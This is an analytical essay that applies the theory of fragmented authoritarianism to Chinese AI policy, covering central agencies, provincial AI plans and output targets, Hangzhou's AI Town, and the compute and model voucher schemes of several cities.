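# Fragmented authoritarianism and local-government promotion of AI in China

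## Fragmented authoritarianism and the division of AI policy in China

Fragmented authoritarianism is a theory of how the Chinese state makes and implements policy. It holds that the top leaders of the Communist Party can decide more or less what they like, but that authority below them is divided among many agencies and several levels of government, which bargain over policies and reshape them during implementation. Political scientists developed the theory in the 1980s from research on China's economic bureaucracies. Others have since applied it to dams, fisheries, foreign trade and, recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

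Chinese provinces, cities, counties and urban districts ("local governments") compete to attract AI firms with subsidies, cheap computing power, land and permission to try out new products. Most of the safety rules come from "the centre", meaning the Party leadership, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the national ministries and commissions in Beijing. Officials whose budgets and careers depend on the local governments do much of the work of applying those rules, so some rules may be applied weakly. The theory of fragmented authoritarianism is useful mainly for suggesting where this might happen, and evidence is needed to establish whether it does and which rules are affected.

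### The theory and its limits

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the fragmented authoritarianism framework in 1988, in *Policy Making in China*. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, summarises their claim that a policy made at the centre becomes increasingly malleable to the aims of the agencies and regions that must enforce it.

*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton 1992) describes a state in which every office has a rank and a large project usually needs the agreement of several offices, none of which can give orders to the others. The offices therefore bargain, which the theory defines as "negotiations over resources among units that effectively have mutual veto power." Bargaining became more common after the market reforms that began in the late 1970s. Local governments acquired "extrabudgetary" funds, money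 from outside the central budget, and a city with its own money could be less attentive to Beijing. Leaders also purged and demoted fewer of the people who had backed losing proposals, so officials argued harder for their own projects. Beijing also encouraged many offices to raise part of their own funding, which gave them income to protect.

Authority in China is divided horizontally among agencies at the same level, such as the ministries in Beijing, and vertically between the centre, provinces, cities and districts. Both kinds of fragmentation appeared in a dispute that Mertha reconstructed from interviews. In 2003 Yunnan province wanted 13 large hydropower stations on the Nu River. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central economic planner, approved the plan in two days, and the state-owned power company hurried to get it past the State Council before a new law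 on environmental impact assessment took effect on 1 December. Officials at the national environmental agency objected, but they were too weak to win alone, so they turned to scientists, journalists and campaigners. Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project in February 2004. Mertha calls such outsiders "policy entrepreneurs" and argues that divisions between agencies allow them to take part in Chinese policymaking.

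Readers of the theory tend to forget that it does not describe a weak centre, as the Nu River case also illustrates. Lieberthal and Lampton placed it between two older pictures of China, one in which the leaders decide and the country follows, and a "cellular" one in which localities block whatever comes down to them. They found that even in the late 1980s hardly anyone questioned the top leaders' right to overrule everybody else. Barry Naughton, a contributor to their volume, added that the reforms had moved money down to the localities but information and expertise up to Beijing.

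The evidence for the theory came overwhelmingly from the economic bureaucracies, one of six clusters into which Lieberthal and Lampton sort the Chinese state. Contributors who studied education, personnel management and the military found much less bargaining. Bargaining seems to need at least tangible resources to bargain over and a policy loose enough to leave room in its execution. Melanie Manion's chapter on the retirement of officials found that the officials in the middle treated a vague policy as equivalent to no policy at all. Subsidies for AI firms are economic policy, while the control of political speech belongs to the propaganda cluster, where the Party sets the limits. The theory therefore implies that local interests should bend some AI rules much more than others.

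Huw Roberts and colleagues described Chinese AI governance as fragmented authoritarianism in 2023, according to Chen and Xu (2025) in *State, Society, and Market*. Chen and Xu think that state-centred accounts leave out how far firms and social groups help to write the rules. Other scholars contend that Xi Jinping's reforms have exposed the theory's limits, according to an essay from the Japan Forum on International Relations.

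### One office, two superiors

The simplest illustration of divided authority, from Shen (2022) in *Local Governance in China*, is a city's environmental protection bureau before a reform in the second half of the 2010s.

The city's environmental bureau had two superiors. The provincial environmental bureau supervised its work and passed down demands from the ministry in Beijing, while the city government ran it and paid for much of it. Chinese officials call the first kind of authority *tiao*, the line that runs from a ministry down through its offices at each level, and the second *kuai*, the block of territory a local government rules. The provincial bureau had no power over the city government because the two were not in the same line.

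Suppose a chemical plant that pays a good part of a city's taxes breaks its discharge limit. The provincial environmental bureau wants the plant fined, but the mayor, who decides the city inspectors' budget, wants it to keep running. Shen found that city bureaus tended to side with the city in such conflicts. Some also lived partly on the fees that polluters paid, a practice they called "consuming pollution levies", so they lost income when pollution fell. One bureau employee said that when a river runs black, the public demands that the bureau chief swim in it, but "the one who should go swim is the party secretary", the city's most powerful official.

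Beijing has moved some regulators from local to provincial control to fight "local protectionism". Mertha's earlier article, *China's "Soft" Centralization*, found that this worked to some extent, but that it shifted fragmentation from between territories to between agencies more than it reduced it.

### Why local officials promote industry

Each level of the Chinese state selects the officials of the level below. Superiors are supposed to judge them on integrity, competence, diligence, achievement and honesty, but Shen writes that economic development dominated the judgement of competence and achievement until about 2010. Of the 781 city Party secretaries who served between 2000 and 2010, 423 were promoted afterwards, 333 moved sideways and 25 were demoted. They typically served four years, which gave them little time to impress their superiors.

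Scholars call the resulting contest a promotion tournament, and the growth targets for 2006 illustrate how officials outbid one another. The national target was 7.5 per cent, but Hubei province set itself 10 per cent and its capital, Wuhan, 12 per cent. No city in the province aimed below 10 per cent. The same set of targets also included a 20 per cent cut in energy used per unit of output, but every city in Hubei adopted that figure from Beijing unchanged.

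Part of the reason is that growth is easy to see. Superiors who distrusted a city's reported figures could check its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending, whereas air quality was harder to measure and easier to manipulate. AI safety is probably even harder to verify, since its successes are mostly accidents that did not happen, but a visiting superior can see a new industrial park with a well-known company in it.

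Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, extend the argument to AI. They draw on the political scientist Pierre Landry, who argued that superiors assess Party officials ("cadres") on both compliance with central directives and measurable development. Cheng and Lim add that under Xi this assessment has become more explicitly tied to strategic sectors, so an official who brings AI into the local economy gets credit for both the growth and visible loyalty to a national goal.

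The tournament's importance is easy to overstate. Shen notes that promotion also depends on connections, loyalty to superiors and even personality, and that some officials know their next post from the day they arrive. More importantly, the central government sets the criteria for judging officials and can change them. Since the early 1990s social stability has been a target "with veto power", meaning that failing to meet it can cancel good results on every other target. The plan for 2006–10 made cuts in sulphur dioxide binding. The tournament therefore has no built-in bias against safety. It rewards whatever superiors measure, so officials would presumably attend to a safety target with veto power.

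Even local officials with no hope of promotion have to pay their staff. Almost 70 per cent of Chinese government spending comes from localities, and cities receive targets for tax revenue and unemployment as well as growth. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that by 2023 local debt had become so severe that many governments could not pay salaries. Governments in that position find it hard to turn away firms that may bring taxes and jobs.

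Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, compared the national AI plan of 2017 with the provincial policies that cite it, and found that the provinces put their own economies first and did not share the central government's security ambitions. The study coded security as defence, national security and cooperation between the military and civilian industry. It therefore provides much evidence about what provinces want from AI, but little about how they inspect it or whether they are indifferent to its safety.

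### Local experiments under central control

A city that departs from national policy may be doing what Beijing wants. Heilmann (2008), in *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, studied three decades of reform in China's state-owned enterprises and found a way of making policy that "legitimizes local initiative while maintaining ultimate hierarchical control". Localities try something out, and the centre keeps the power to adopt it across the country or end it. This kind of *policy experimentation* is common. *Policy Experimentation in China* covers trials since the 1980s in which the government tested policies in different regions, often in several waves, before deciding whether to roll them out nationally. Heilmann did not think the method efficient, because it left the state firms' privileges alone for years and wasted resources, but officials and managers learned new habits from it and opposition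 to larger reforms weakened.

On this view, local variation is a tool of the centre, so a permissive city is not evidence that the centre has lost control. But an authorised experiment can look identical to plain evasion for quite a while. For example, JD.com, a large online retailer, signed a cooperation agreement with Shaanxi province in 2015, and in 2017 it got permission to test drone deliveries across the province, well ahead of national approval. In 2018 the national aviation regulator named JD.com the lead company of an official pilot there. Cheng and Lim interpret this as local protection that let the company get around a more cautious national regulator. The case fits Heilmann's scheme equally well, since a province tried something and the centre took it up. Choosing between these readings requires knowing whether the regulator could still have refused in 2018, when a provincial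 government and a major company were already committed, and the dates alone do not show this.

### Who does what

Four central bodies matter most for AI. The roles below draw on Cheng and Lim and Singer and Sheehan.

| Central body | Role in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Lead regulator of online content, data and algorithms. First signatory of the rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes (2023) and generative AI (2023). Keeps the register of algorithms. |
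| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promoter and regulator at once. Issued the AI industry plan for 2018–20, co-signed all three sets of CAC rules and regulates the manufacture of civilian drones. |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planner. Second signatory of the generative AI rules. Its rise came with reviews of what new regulations would cost the economy. |
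| Ministry of Science and Technology | Led the carrying out of the 2017 national AI plan. Names pilot zones and "AI national champions", firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent with an assigned field to lead. |

The balance among these agencies has shifted. Singer and Sheehan describe a period of investment and light regulation under the science ministry from 2017, then a period of control from 2020 in which the CAC took over. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while China's economy was doing badly, the NDRC gained influence as a counterweight to the CAC.

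The CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars published objections, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July, was milder. Seven agencies signed it, with the NDRC listed directly after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat signing order as one measure of an agency's influence. The fragmentation in this case was horizontal, since their account of how the rules were softened includes ministries, experts and firms but no local governments.

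Local governments have more practical powers. They control subsidies, tax relief, land and investment funds, and they issue permits for pilot schemes on local streets and in industrial zones. Local offices, including the provincial branches of the CAC, also do much of the first-line inspection. Without these resources, a national ministry can write a rule but will struggle to apply it.

### Four meanings of safety

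The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for problems that have little in common. At least four need separating. (Economic waste, such as a half-empty data centre, is a real cost of local competition but not a safety problem in any of these senses.)

Content control means keeping AI systems from producing material that the Party forbids, especially on politics. Before 2022, "AI safety" in China largely meant content control, and this is still the CAC's main work. The CAC's specialised teams audit how reliably models give acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Local governments would gain little from being lax about content control and could lose a good deal.

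Cybersecurity is the protection of networks and data against intrusion, theft and leaks. China regulates it through general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which apply to AI companies much as they do to banks.

Product safety concerns injury and loss from a particular product in use, such as a driverless car that hits someone, a drone that falls, or a medical program that misses a tumour. The ministry or regulator that covers the sector is responsible, and local authorities often issue the permits. Product safety also combines money, prestige and unfinished national rules, conditions close to those under which Lieberthal and Lampton would expect bargaining.

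Severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, include the loss of human control over an AI system and its use to cause mass casualties. Chinese concern about these risks is more recent. Singer and Sheehan trace it from senior academics to a July 2024 Party decision that called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and then to a warning from Xi about unprecedented risks. When they wrote in mid-2025, the steps they could list were mostly declarations, early work on monitoring and emergency response, and voluntary commitments by companies. Local governments have little to undermine where the centre has few binding rules, so any weakness in the oversight of frontier models may have nothing to do with local promotion of AI.

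### What would count as weakened oversight

Here, weakened oversight means that a local government waives, delays or fails to enforce a central safety rule that applies to a company, or gets the rule changed by lobbying. There is precedent for the first three. Kostka and Nahm (2017), in *Central–Local Relations*, report a consensus among scholars of China's environment that even good national laws suffered from poor enforcement, delay and widespread shirking because of how the state financed local governments and judged their officials. Cheng and Lim see something similar in AI, where local officials competing for important firms "defer, relax, or selectively interpret" requirements. However, their evidence is a handful of cases, and they do not measure how common the practice is.

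It matters whether there is a national rule for a city to waive. Meituan, a food delivery company, began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator approved them. National rules on drone flights took effect only in January 2024. Shenzhen was permissive, but for much of this period it had no specific national standard to waive, so it may be more accurate to say that the city moved faster than Beijing.

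Lobbying is harder to trace. Mertha describes a case from outside AI. Huang Fajing, who owned a cigarette-lighter factory in the city of Wenzhou, fought a European plan to require child-resistant lighters. Local and national offices told him in 2001 that lighters had no strategic importance. He invited 17 other factory owners and the press to a conference at his own expense and presented the rule as one more foreign attempt to hold China back. A new bureau of the Ministry of Commerce, which was looking for a first case, took up the cause and sent delegations to Europe for years. The European Union kept a ban on lighters without child resistance, but in effect dropped the two-euro price threshold that the Chinese makers had objected to. A small local industry can therefore win the support of a national ministry. However, the rule was foreign, and Beijing gave up nothing by opposing it. A Chinese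 safety rule backed by a Chinese ministry would be harder to fight.

Evidence that a city pays subsidies only to firms that meet central safety requirements would count against the claim, because the money would strengthen those requirements. Cheng and Lim argue that local finance already works as a form of regulation by steering firms towards national goals. But the goals in most of their examples are industrial ones such as robotics and data centres, and a subsidy for building robots does not show that anyone checks their safety. Quick intervention from Beijing would also count against the claim, especially if it came before anyone was hurt. In the Nu River case, the premier's order came about half a year after the planner's approval, before construction had begun.

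An inspectorate may be lax because the mayor wants the company in the city or because nobody on its staff understands the technology. Cheng and Lim mention both career incentives and limited technical capacity. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. The most convincing evidence would come from places or periods in which the local incentive changed while the rule and the inspectors stayed the same.

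## Provincial AI plans and industrial parks after 2017

The central document behind most local AI policy is the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The State Council sent it to every provincial government and ministry with a cover notice that read "please carefully implement". The plan set national output targets for the "core" AI industry, roughly the companies whose main product is AI, of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The targets for related industries were 1, 5 and 10 trillion yuan for the same years.

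In the plan, the State Council treats local governments mainly as builders of industry. Under the heading "Create AI innovation heights" in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it tells them to form AI clusters around their area's existing strengths. It also calls for national AI industrial parks inside existing high-tech zones, cheap shared workspaces near universities, and trials in promising places for others to copy.

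A separate passage on safety supervision promises testing methods, early warning and a system of accountability, and by 2025 China was to have the capacity for "AI security assessment and control". But the passage contains no figures and does not mention local governments. A governor who wanted to show that his province was carrying out the plan therefore had a numerical target to exceed for output but none for safety.

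### What the provinces wrote

Local governments had money to respond with. By 2015–16 they accounted for 59 per cent of China's public spending on science and technology, up from 48 per cent in 2007–11, according to an essay by Jeffrey Ding for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Ding counted at least 30 AI policies from more than 20 provinces by the end of 2018. Cities and districts followed with their own. In 2022 Shanghai's Xuhui district introduced new AI subsidies through its Science and Technology Commission's *关于进一步推动徐汇区人工智能产业高质量发展的扶持意见*, which cites the State Council's plan, Shanghai's 2017 policy for carrying it out, and the district's own 2020 policy.

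Khanal and colleagues collected 580 provincial policy documents from 2017 to 2022, mainly by searching two databases for titles containing "artificial intelligence", and counted words that signal strategic concerns. "National security" appears 8 times in the national plan and 4 times in all the provincial plans together. Terms for international competition appear 14 times in the national plan and 11 times in the provincial ones. Defence is mentioned more often in the provincial plans (14 times against 11), but mostly by provinces with a large arms industry to promote, such as Shaanxi, Jilin and Sichuan. The plans of several provinces, including Shanghai and the city of Beijing, contain none of these terms. Anhui was concerned about competition from other provinces, and one reason it gave for writing a plan was that some of them already had one.

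The counts show priorities but do not measure enforcement. Provinces do not run foreign policy or the armed forces, so they have little reason to discuss either in an industrial plan. A province's inspection duties would mostly appear in other documents, such as traffic rules or the procedures of its cyberspace office, and a search for "artificial intelligence" in titles would miss many of these.

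Khanal and colleagues also tried to explain why provinces responded so differently, using fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. This method scores each province between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to a group, such as "provinces with strong AI companies". It identifies combinations of memberships that regularly accompany an outcome, instead of estimating the separate effect of each factor. The factors were the strength of a province's AI companies, the strength of its universities, its income per head and its political authority. They measured this last factor with an index based on how many members of the Party's Central Committee were born, studied or worked in the province.

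No single factor was necessary for a province to issue a long-term AI plan. Provinces tended to issue one if they had strong universities, or if they had both strong companies and political authority. Both combinations of factors associated with issuing many AI policies included high income. The analysis found only one combination associated with a fast response: strong companies and political authority but weaker universities, as in Anhui, Shandong, Fujian and Guangdong. This last result looks shaky because Anhui took 623 days to respond according to the study's own table, while Zhejiang, which has strong universities, took 136.

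Beijing was an exception. It was far ahead of the rest of the country in AI but took almost six years to issue its plan. Khanal and colleagues suggest that the city could act independently, and that its Party secretary for much of that time, Cai Qi, was close enough to Xi Jinping not to need a quick show of loyalty. Guangxi, a poor region on the Vietnamese border, was another exception. It was among the most active provinces on paper because its leaders hoped that AI would bring business with Southeast Asia. A province that issues a plan quickly may therefore be showing loyalty or ambition more than capacity.

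The analysis does not measure enforcement. One of its outcomes is the variety of policy instruments a province uses, but it groups permits, bans and mandates into a single category called "authority", so a province that bans something is scored the same in that category as one that issues permits.

### The targets and what became of them

Khanal and colleagues calculated that provincial targets for the core AI industry in 2020 added up to 432 billion yuan, almost three times the national target. For 2025, the targets of only eight provinces totaled 704 billion yuan, compared with a national target of 400 billion. About half the provinces set no target, so the full ambitions were presumably larger.

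| Core AI industry (billion yuan) | Target for 2020 | Target for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National plan | 150 | 400 |
| Sum of provincial targets | 432 | 704 |
| Beijing (city) | 112 | 300 |
| Shanghai | 100 | none |
| Guangdong | 50 | 150 |
| Sichuan | 50 | 100 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Khanal and colleagues estimated Beijing's 112 billion from a target for a later year, but the sum for 2020 would still be 320 billion without it. Ding's total was 429 billion, and the political scientist Jinghan Zeng reached 344 billion from 11 provinces. The three counts draw on many of the same plans, so they are not really independent, but in all of them the provinces together promised more than twice what the centre had asked for.

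The targets for 2020 were unrealistic. Estimates of the industry's size that year ranged from 40 to 160 billion yuan, according to Zeng. But Beijing had exceeded its 2025 target by 2024, when its core AI industry reached nearly 350 billion yuan, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025). Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) reported that Guangdong passed 300 billion yuan in 2025, twice its target.

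It is hard to tell whether the provinces were right, because the same governments set the targets and report the results, and they seem to count different things. The Beijing city government described its 350 billion as half the national total, which implies about 700 billion for the whole country in 2024. A year later, according to Xinhua, 394 AI companies in Shanghai alone had an output of over 637 billion. Growth could explain part of the difference, but a looser definition of an AI company probably explains much more.

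Announced funding is an equally poor guide to actual spending. In his essay for Nesta, Ding notes that Tianjin's 15-billion-dollar AI fund, which alarmed some American analysts, was not an annual figure, was not focused on research and was not an actual outlay. The targets and funds do show that the provinces were inclined to promote AI. They also fit the promotion tournament well, since officials competed to announce the highest figure on a measure that the centre had chosen, but they are not evidence that anyone skipped an inspection.

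### Did the provinces follow Beijing?

Zeng (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the State Council's 2017 plan recognised a local movement more than it started one, whereas many foreign accounts treat the plan as a national command that the provinces obeyed. By the end of 2016, 14 provinces had already announced 20 AI plans, and all 14 issued more after the State Council's plan appeared. Many of the new plans continued or modified the old ones, which Zeng calls "old wine in a new bottle". Relabelling them let the provinces seek central support for what they were already doing.

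In Zeng's account, the provinces competed with each other rather than working together. They offered similar tax breaks, rent concessions and subsidies to the same small pool of companies and engineers. In 2018 more than eight provinces and cities held large AI conferences and competed for the same famous guests, such as Jack Ma of Alibaba. One of Zeng's interviewees complained of "irrational competition driven by GDP targets". Zeng thinks the central government tolerated the disorder because it wanted growth from AI above all, and because the Party had learned from the Mao era that central planning does not produce growth.

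One problem with the argument is that the term "AI" is vague, as Zeng himself stresses, so it is unclear which early plans should count. His example from Guangdong is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing". Some early plans may also have followed an earlier lead from the central government, whose Internet Plus programme had named AI as a growth sector in 2015. Reviewing Zeng's later book on the subject in *Book Review*, Forsyth accepts that Chinese AI policy has many sides but finds Zeng less persuasive on the claim that it is not unified.

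The evidence fits an account in which local governments moved early and central endorsement then gave them more to gain or lose. Even if Zeng is entirely right about industry, the centre is not necessarily weak on safety. In his account, it leaves industry to local governments because it wants growth, a reason that does not apply to censorship.

### Hangzhou's AI Town

Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, opened its AI Town on 9 July 2017, a day after the date on the State Council's plan and 11 days before the plan was published. The town is an industrial park, a zone where a local government gathers companies from one industry and offers them premises, money and services. It covers 3.43 square kilometres of Future Sci-Tech City, a larger development zone in Yuhang district, next to Alibaba's headquarters. The first phase consisted of 11 high-rise buildings with offices, flats, hotels,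 restaurants and gyms, according to Shanghai Daily's *China gets an AI town*.

Such a park starts with land and buildings, and then competes on rent. The head of one software company in Future Sci-Tech City told China Securities Journal (2025) that the company had received rent and research subsidies after a simple review, which eased its first years. Other parks publish exact terms. The Qianhai Authority in Shenzhen pays qualifying AI companies 60 yuan per square metre a month towards their offices for 36 months. Yicai Global's *China's Major Cities Intensify Tech Rivalry With Free Office Incentives* reported that a robotics park elsewhere in Hangzhou offered three years without rent, which saved one start-up 164,000 yuan a year.

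City and district governments add funds and grants. Hangzhou planned a 100-billion-yuan AI industry fund by the end of 2025 and grants of up to 50 million yuan per project, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government (2025). Its 2026 plan for start-ups offers smaller projects up to 1 million yuan and admits qualified founders to the city's talent programme (Hangzhou Municipal Government, *Hangzhou launches three-year AI entrepreneurship plan*, 2026). China Daily (2025) reported that Suzhou, a rival city, has offered leading AI specialists up to 100 million yuan in project funding and a housing subsidy of 10 million yuan. Many cities also subsidise computing power through vouchers.

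At least one local offer rewards compliance with a central safety rule. Shangcheng, another Hangzhou district, proposed in its draft *上城区打造人工智能先导区若干政策措施* to pay companies up to 500,000 yuan towards testing and related costs once their generative AI models had completed registration with the CAC. This payment would support both AI promotion and oversight, but it is a weaker incentive than withholding support from companies that do not register.

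AI Town's results are hard to isolate. Its three-year goals were more than 10 research institutes, 30 incubators, 50 leading specialists and support for 1,000 projects, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China (Hangzhou) Artificial Intelligence Town* (2020), and these are mostly measures of activity. The opening figures are also uncertain. Zhejiang Provincial Government's *AI town opens in Hangzhou* (2017) says that more than 90 companies moved in on the first day, whereas Shanghai Daily says that more than 90 institutions had agreed to move in.

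The wider district has prospered. At the end of 2025, Yuhang had 180 larger companies in the core AI industry, with revenue above 118 billion yuan, according to a promotional article by Tang and Liang (2026), *未来之城锻造解锁未来之钥*. Its target for 2026 is 150 billion yuan, the same as the State Council's national target for 2020. But Alibaba was there before the town opened, and the district totals don't show how many of the other companies would have come without it.

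Vacancy rates in China's industrial parks were between 30 and 50 per cent in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's Cities Offer Rent-Free Industrial Parks in Battle to Lure Startups* (2025). In June 2024 the State Council had banned the use of cheap land, tax benefits and direct subsidies to attract companies. Within a year Shenzhen, Suzhou and Chengdu were offering free space in industrial parks. It is unclear whether the ban's wording covers free rent, but free rent serves much the same purpose as the subsidies the central government wanted to stop. Fragmented authoritarianism predicts this kind of local adaptation, although the rule concerned economic competition and not safety.

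Debt gives local governments another reason to persist. According to Shorenstein APARC's *How China's Debt-Ridden Local Governments Are Rewriting Their Economic Development Playbook*, the political scientist Jean Oi found during fieldwork in Shandong and Jiangsu in 2024 that localities were building integrated parks and turning the indebted companies they borrow through into venture investors. A government that owns part of a start-up has a financial interest in its success, whether or not that success helps any official get promoted.

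### Specialisation and rivalry by 2026

Official accounts in 2026 present the provinces as complementing one another. Xinhua describes an AI industry that is "locally tailored but nationally coordinated", in which Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong lead across the board and other provinces specialise. Anhui makes chips, Hubei focuses on optical communications, and Guizhou and Inner Mongolia use their clean energy to run computing centres.

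The provinces do specialise, and some of this was visible in their earlier plans. Shaanxi wanted to lead in defence applications, and Yunnan aimed at customers in South and Southeast Asia. But specialisation is limited evidence of coordination. Guizhou would host computing centres because of its cheap power, whether or not the central government had assigned it that role. Central officials have also criticised localities for duplicating one another's investments, and Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong have all made "global AI competitiveness" a goal for 2026–30.

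Cities and districts also competed in their response to "AI Plus", the State Council's August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy. Hangzhou set out to become China's "first city" for AI innovation, and its Xihu district promised to be the mainstay of that effort, according to a promotional article by Ding, Lü and Teng (2026) in *紫金港科技城*. The neighbouring Yuhang district wants to be its core. Shanghai has AI towns in two districts, so a founder who dislikes the terms in one can move to the other without leaving the city. The Pudong town advertises rents from 1 yuan per square metre a day, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI innovation hub unveiled in Zhangjiang* (2025). The Xuhui town plans to offer free workspace and housing for a start-up's first year, according to City News Service's *Shanghai opens new AI innovation town in Xuhui*.

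## Compute vouchers

Companies that train AI models often spend far more on computing than on offices, so cities that compete for them have begun to subsidise computing too. A compute voucher is a local subsidy that pays part of a firm's bill for renting computing power. Many cities also issue model vouchers, which pay part of the cost of using another company's AI model, and some issue vouchers for buying training data.

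The central government encouraged the use of compute vouchers. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, after a meeting in December 2023 the NDRC included them in its guidance for a national programme to build data centres in western China. The programme increases the supply of computing power, and the vouchers help companies pay for it.

In 2024 at least 17 cities offered or had promised vouchers. There seems to be no later national count. Xinhua's magazine *Liaowang* (2026) reported only that many places had such policies by the end of March 2026. Vouchers have also spread beyond the rich coastal cities. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and 20 million for model vouchers, according to Lian Peng (2026). The inland province of Jiangxi has written rules for its own scheme.

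### How a voucher works in Shenzhen

Shenzhen's Science and Technology Innovation Bureau starts by approving data centres. Its application guide, *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025), requires them to have a telecoms licence from MIIT, a system that logs customers' use, and at least 300 petaflops of computing power at 16-bit precision. That is roughly the power of a thousand Nvidia A100 chips, so small operators cannot take part.

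A company, university or research institute in Shenzhen then signs a contract with an approved data centre and applies to the bureau for a voucher. Under the guide for applicants, *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025), the rental bill must be at least 500,000 yuan a year, and the computing must be used to train a large model or to test the results of training. The voucher covers up to 50 per cent of the contract, or up to 60 per cent if the company is less than a year old. No applicant can receive more than 10 million yuan a year, and the bureau's annual budget limits the total awarded. Applicants must also prove that the project leader and two other main team members work full-time in Shenzhen.

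The customer uses the voucher to pay part of the bill and pays the rest itself. Once the data centre has done the work, it claims the value of the voucher from the city. *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) requires it to provide invoices, proof of the customer's own payment, records of the computing and evidence of interim results. The customer and the data centre must have no ownership ties, which stops a corporate group from renting computers to itself and claiming the subsidy.

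A company founded six months ago that rents computing power for 2 million yuan can receive a voucher for up to 1.2 million, while an older company with the same bill can receive up to 1 million. The cap affects neither of them, but it limits the share that much larger customers can get back. A company with a bill of 20 million yuan can still recover half of it, whereas one with a bill of 100 million can recover at most a tenth.

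Shenzhen has promised up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models, according to figures that Cheng and Lim cite. If all of it went on vouchers, 50 applicants receiving the capped amount would use it up, so the published rates are maximums that applicants are not guaranteed to receive.

### Shanghai, Beijing and the competition between cities

In July 2025, Shanghai announced a 1 billion yuan programme: 600 million for compute vouchers, 300 million for model vouchers and 100 million for data. The city pays up to 30 per cent of a company's computing bill, a lower rate than Shenzhen's, but the city and district together can pay up to 100 per cent for young, small companies for up to a year. Model vouchers cover up to half of a contract and data vouchers up to 30 per cent, each with a limit of 5 million yuan. Companies in Shanghai's AI towns can get vouchers for up to 100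 per cent of the cost, with a limit of 1 million yuan for each kind of voucher.

Shanghai's 1 billion yuan is hard to compare with Shenzhen's 500 million because Shanghai's measures do not specify a period. Shenzhen's figure is annual and excludes a further 100 million yuan a year for the use of models.

The rules on combining subsidies also differ. Beijing's 2026 compute voucher scheme caps combined support from all levels of government at half the cost of computing. E-Town, the city's south-eastern development zone, offers more generous model vouchers. In July 2026 it opened a platform that immediately subsidises up to 65 per cent of the purchase price, according to Beijing E-Town (2026).

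*Liaowang* found that vouchers had become a way to lure companies from other places. The head of a Jiangsu software company said the company had set up a joint venture in Shanghai because the city offered computing subsidies and helped it find a partner. The annual limit per company was 10 million yuan in an unnamed southern city and 1 million in the capital of a north-eastern province. People in the industry warned that some places kept raising their subsidy rates and were pushing others into ill-considered schemes.

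### Who benefits

Most vouchers are small by the standards of AI development. *From Vouchers to Visas* puts a typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, enough to help a start-up train a specialised model or run an existing one, but not to train a leading general-purpose model.

Some schemes nonetheless suit larger companies. In *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024), the Shenzhen bureau allowed small and medium-sized companies up to 3 million yuan a year and larger ones up to 2 million. By 2025 the limit was 10 million for all companies. The higher rate for start-ups depends only on a company's age, so a new subsidiary of a large group would seem to qualify.

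Beijing's 2025 scheme favoured large projects more openly. Companies training large models needed a project with at least 80 million yuan of computing, and developers of general-purpose agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) needed one with at least 20 million. In 2026 the city added support for open-source projects and newly registered models, but only up to 1 million yuan for the former and 300,000 for the latter, while research institutes could get 30 million.

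Cloud companies benefit because vouchers bring them customers. Open-source developers in Beijing, for example, qualify by publishing their projects on named platforms, which include the clouds of Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. If computing power is scarce, cloud companies can raise prices and keep part of the subsidy, but if machines stand idle, competition should force them to pass most of it on to customers. Beijing requires prices in line with the market, presumably to prevent overcharging. It also bars either party from owning shares in the other, so a start-up partly owned by Alibaba could not claim for computing it rents from Alibaba's cloud.

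Model vouchers help developers in the same way. Shenzhen's industry bureau (2026) refunds customers up to 30 per cent of what they pay for a model, normally capped at 1 million yuan and never more than 2 million. The developer benefits from the sale even though the refund goes to the customer. The sample forms in Shanghai's application notice, *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), include the names of models from MiniMax and SenseTime, two well-known Chinese developers. The forms do not show who received money, but they show that a large developer can gain from the scheme without applying.

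### Conditions attached to the money

According to *From Vouchers to Visas*, companies can spend model vouchers only on models registered with the CAC. If so, a developer that skips registration loses subsidised customers, and local money supports a central rule. Local documents mostly confirm the registration requirement. Beijing's model vouchers already had it in 2024. In Shenzhen, the seller or an affiliate must have registered the model. Under E-Town's guide, *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026), applicants must upload proof of registration, which they can find in the CAC's public list.

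Shanghai is an exception, since neither its 2025 measures nor its 2026 notice makes registration a condition. Applicants for model vouchers sign a pledge to obey laws on copyright, data security and personal information, and not to use the model in ways that endanger national or public security. The difference may be small in practice, since developers have to register public services anyway, but the notice does not require Shanghai's officials to check that they have done so.

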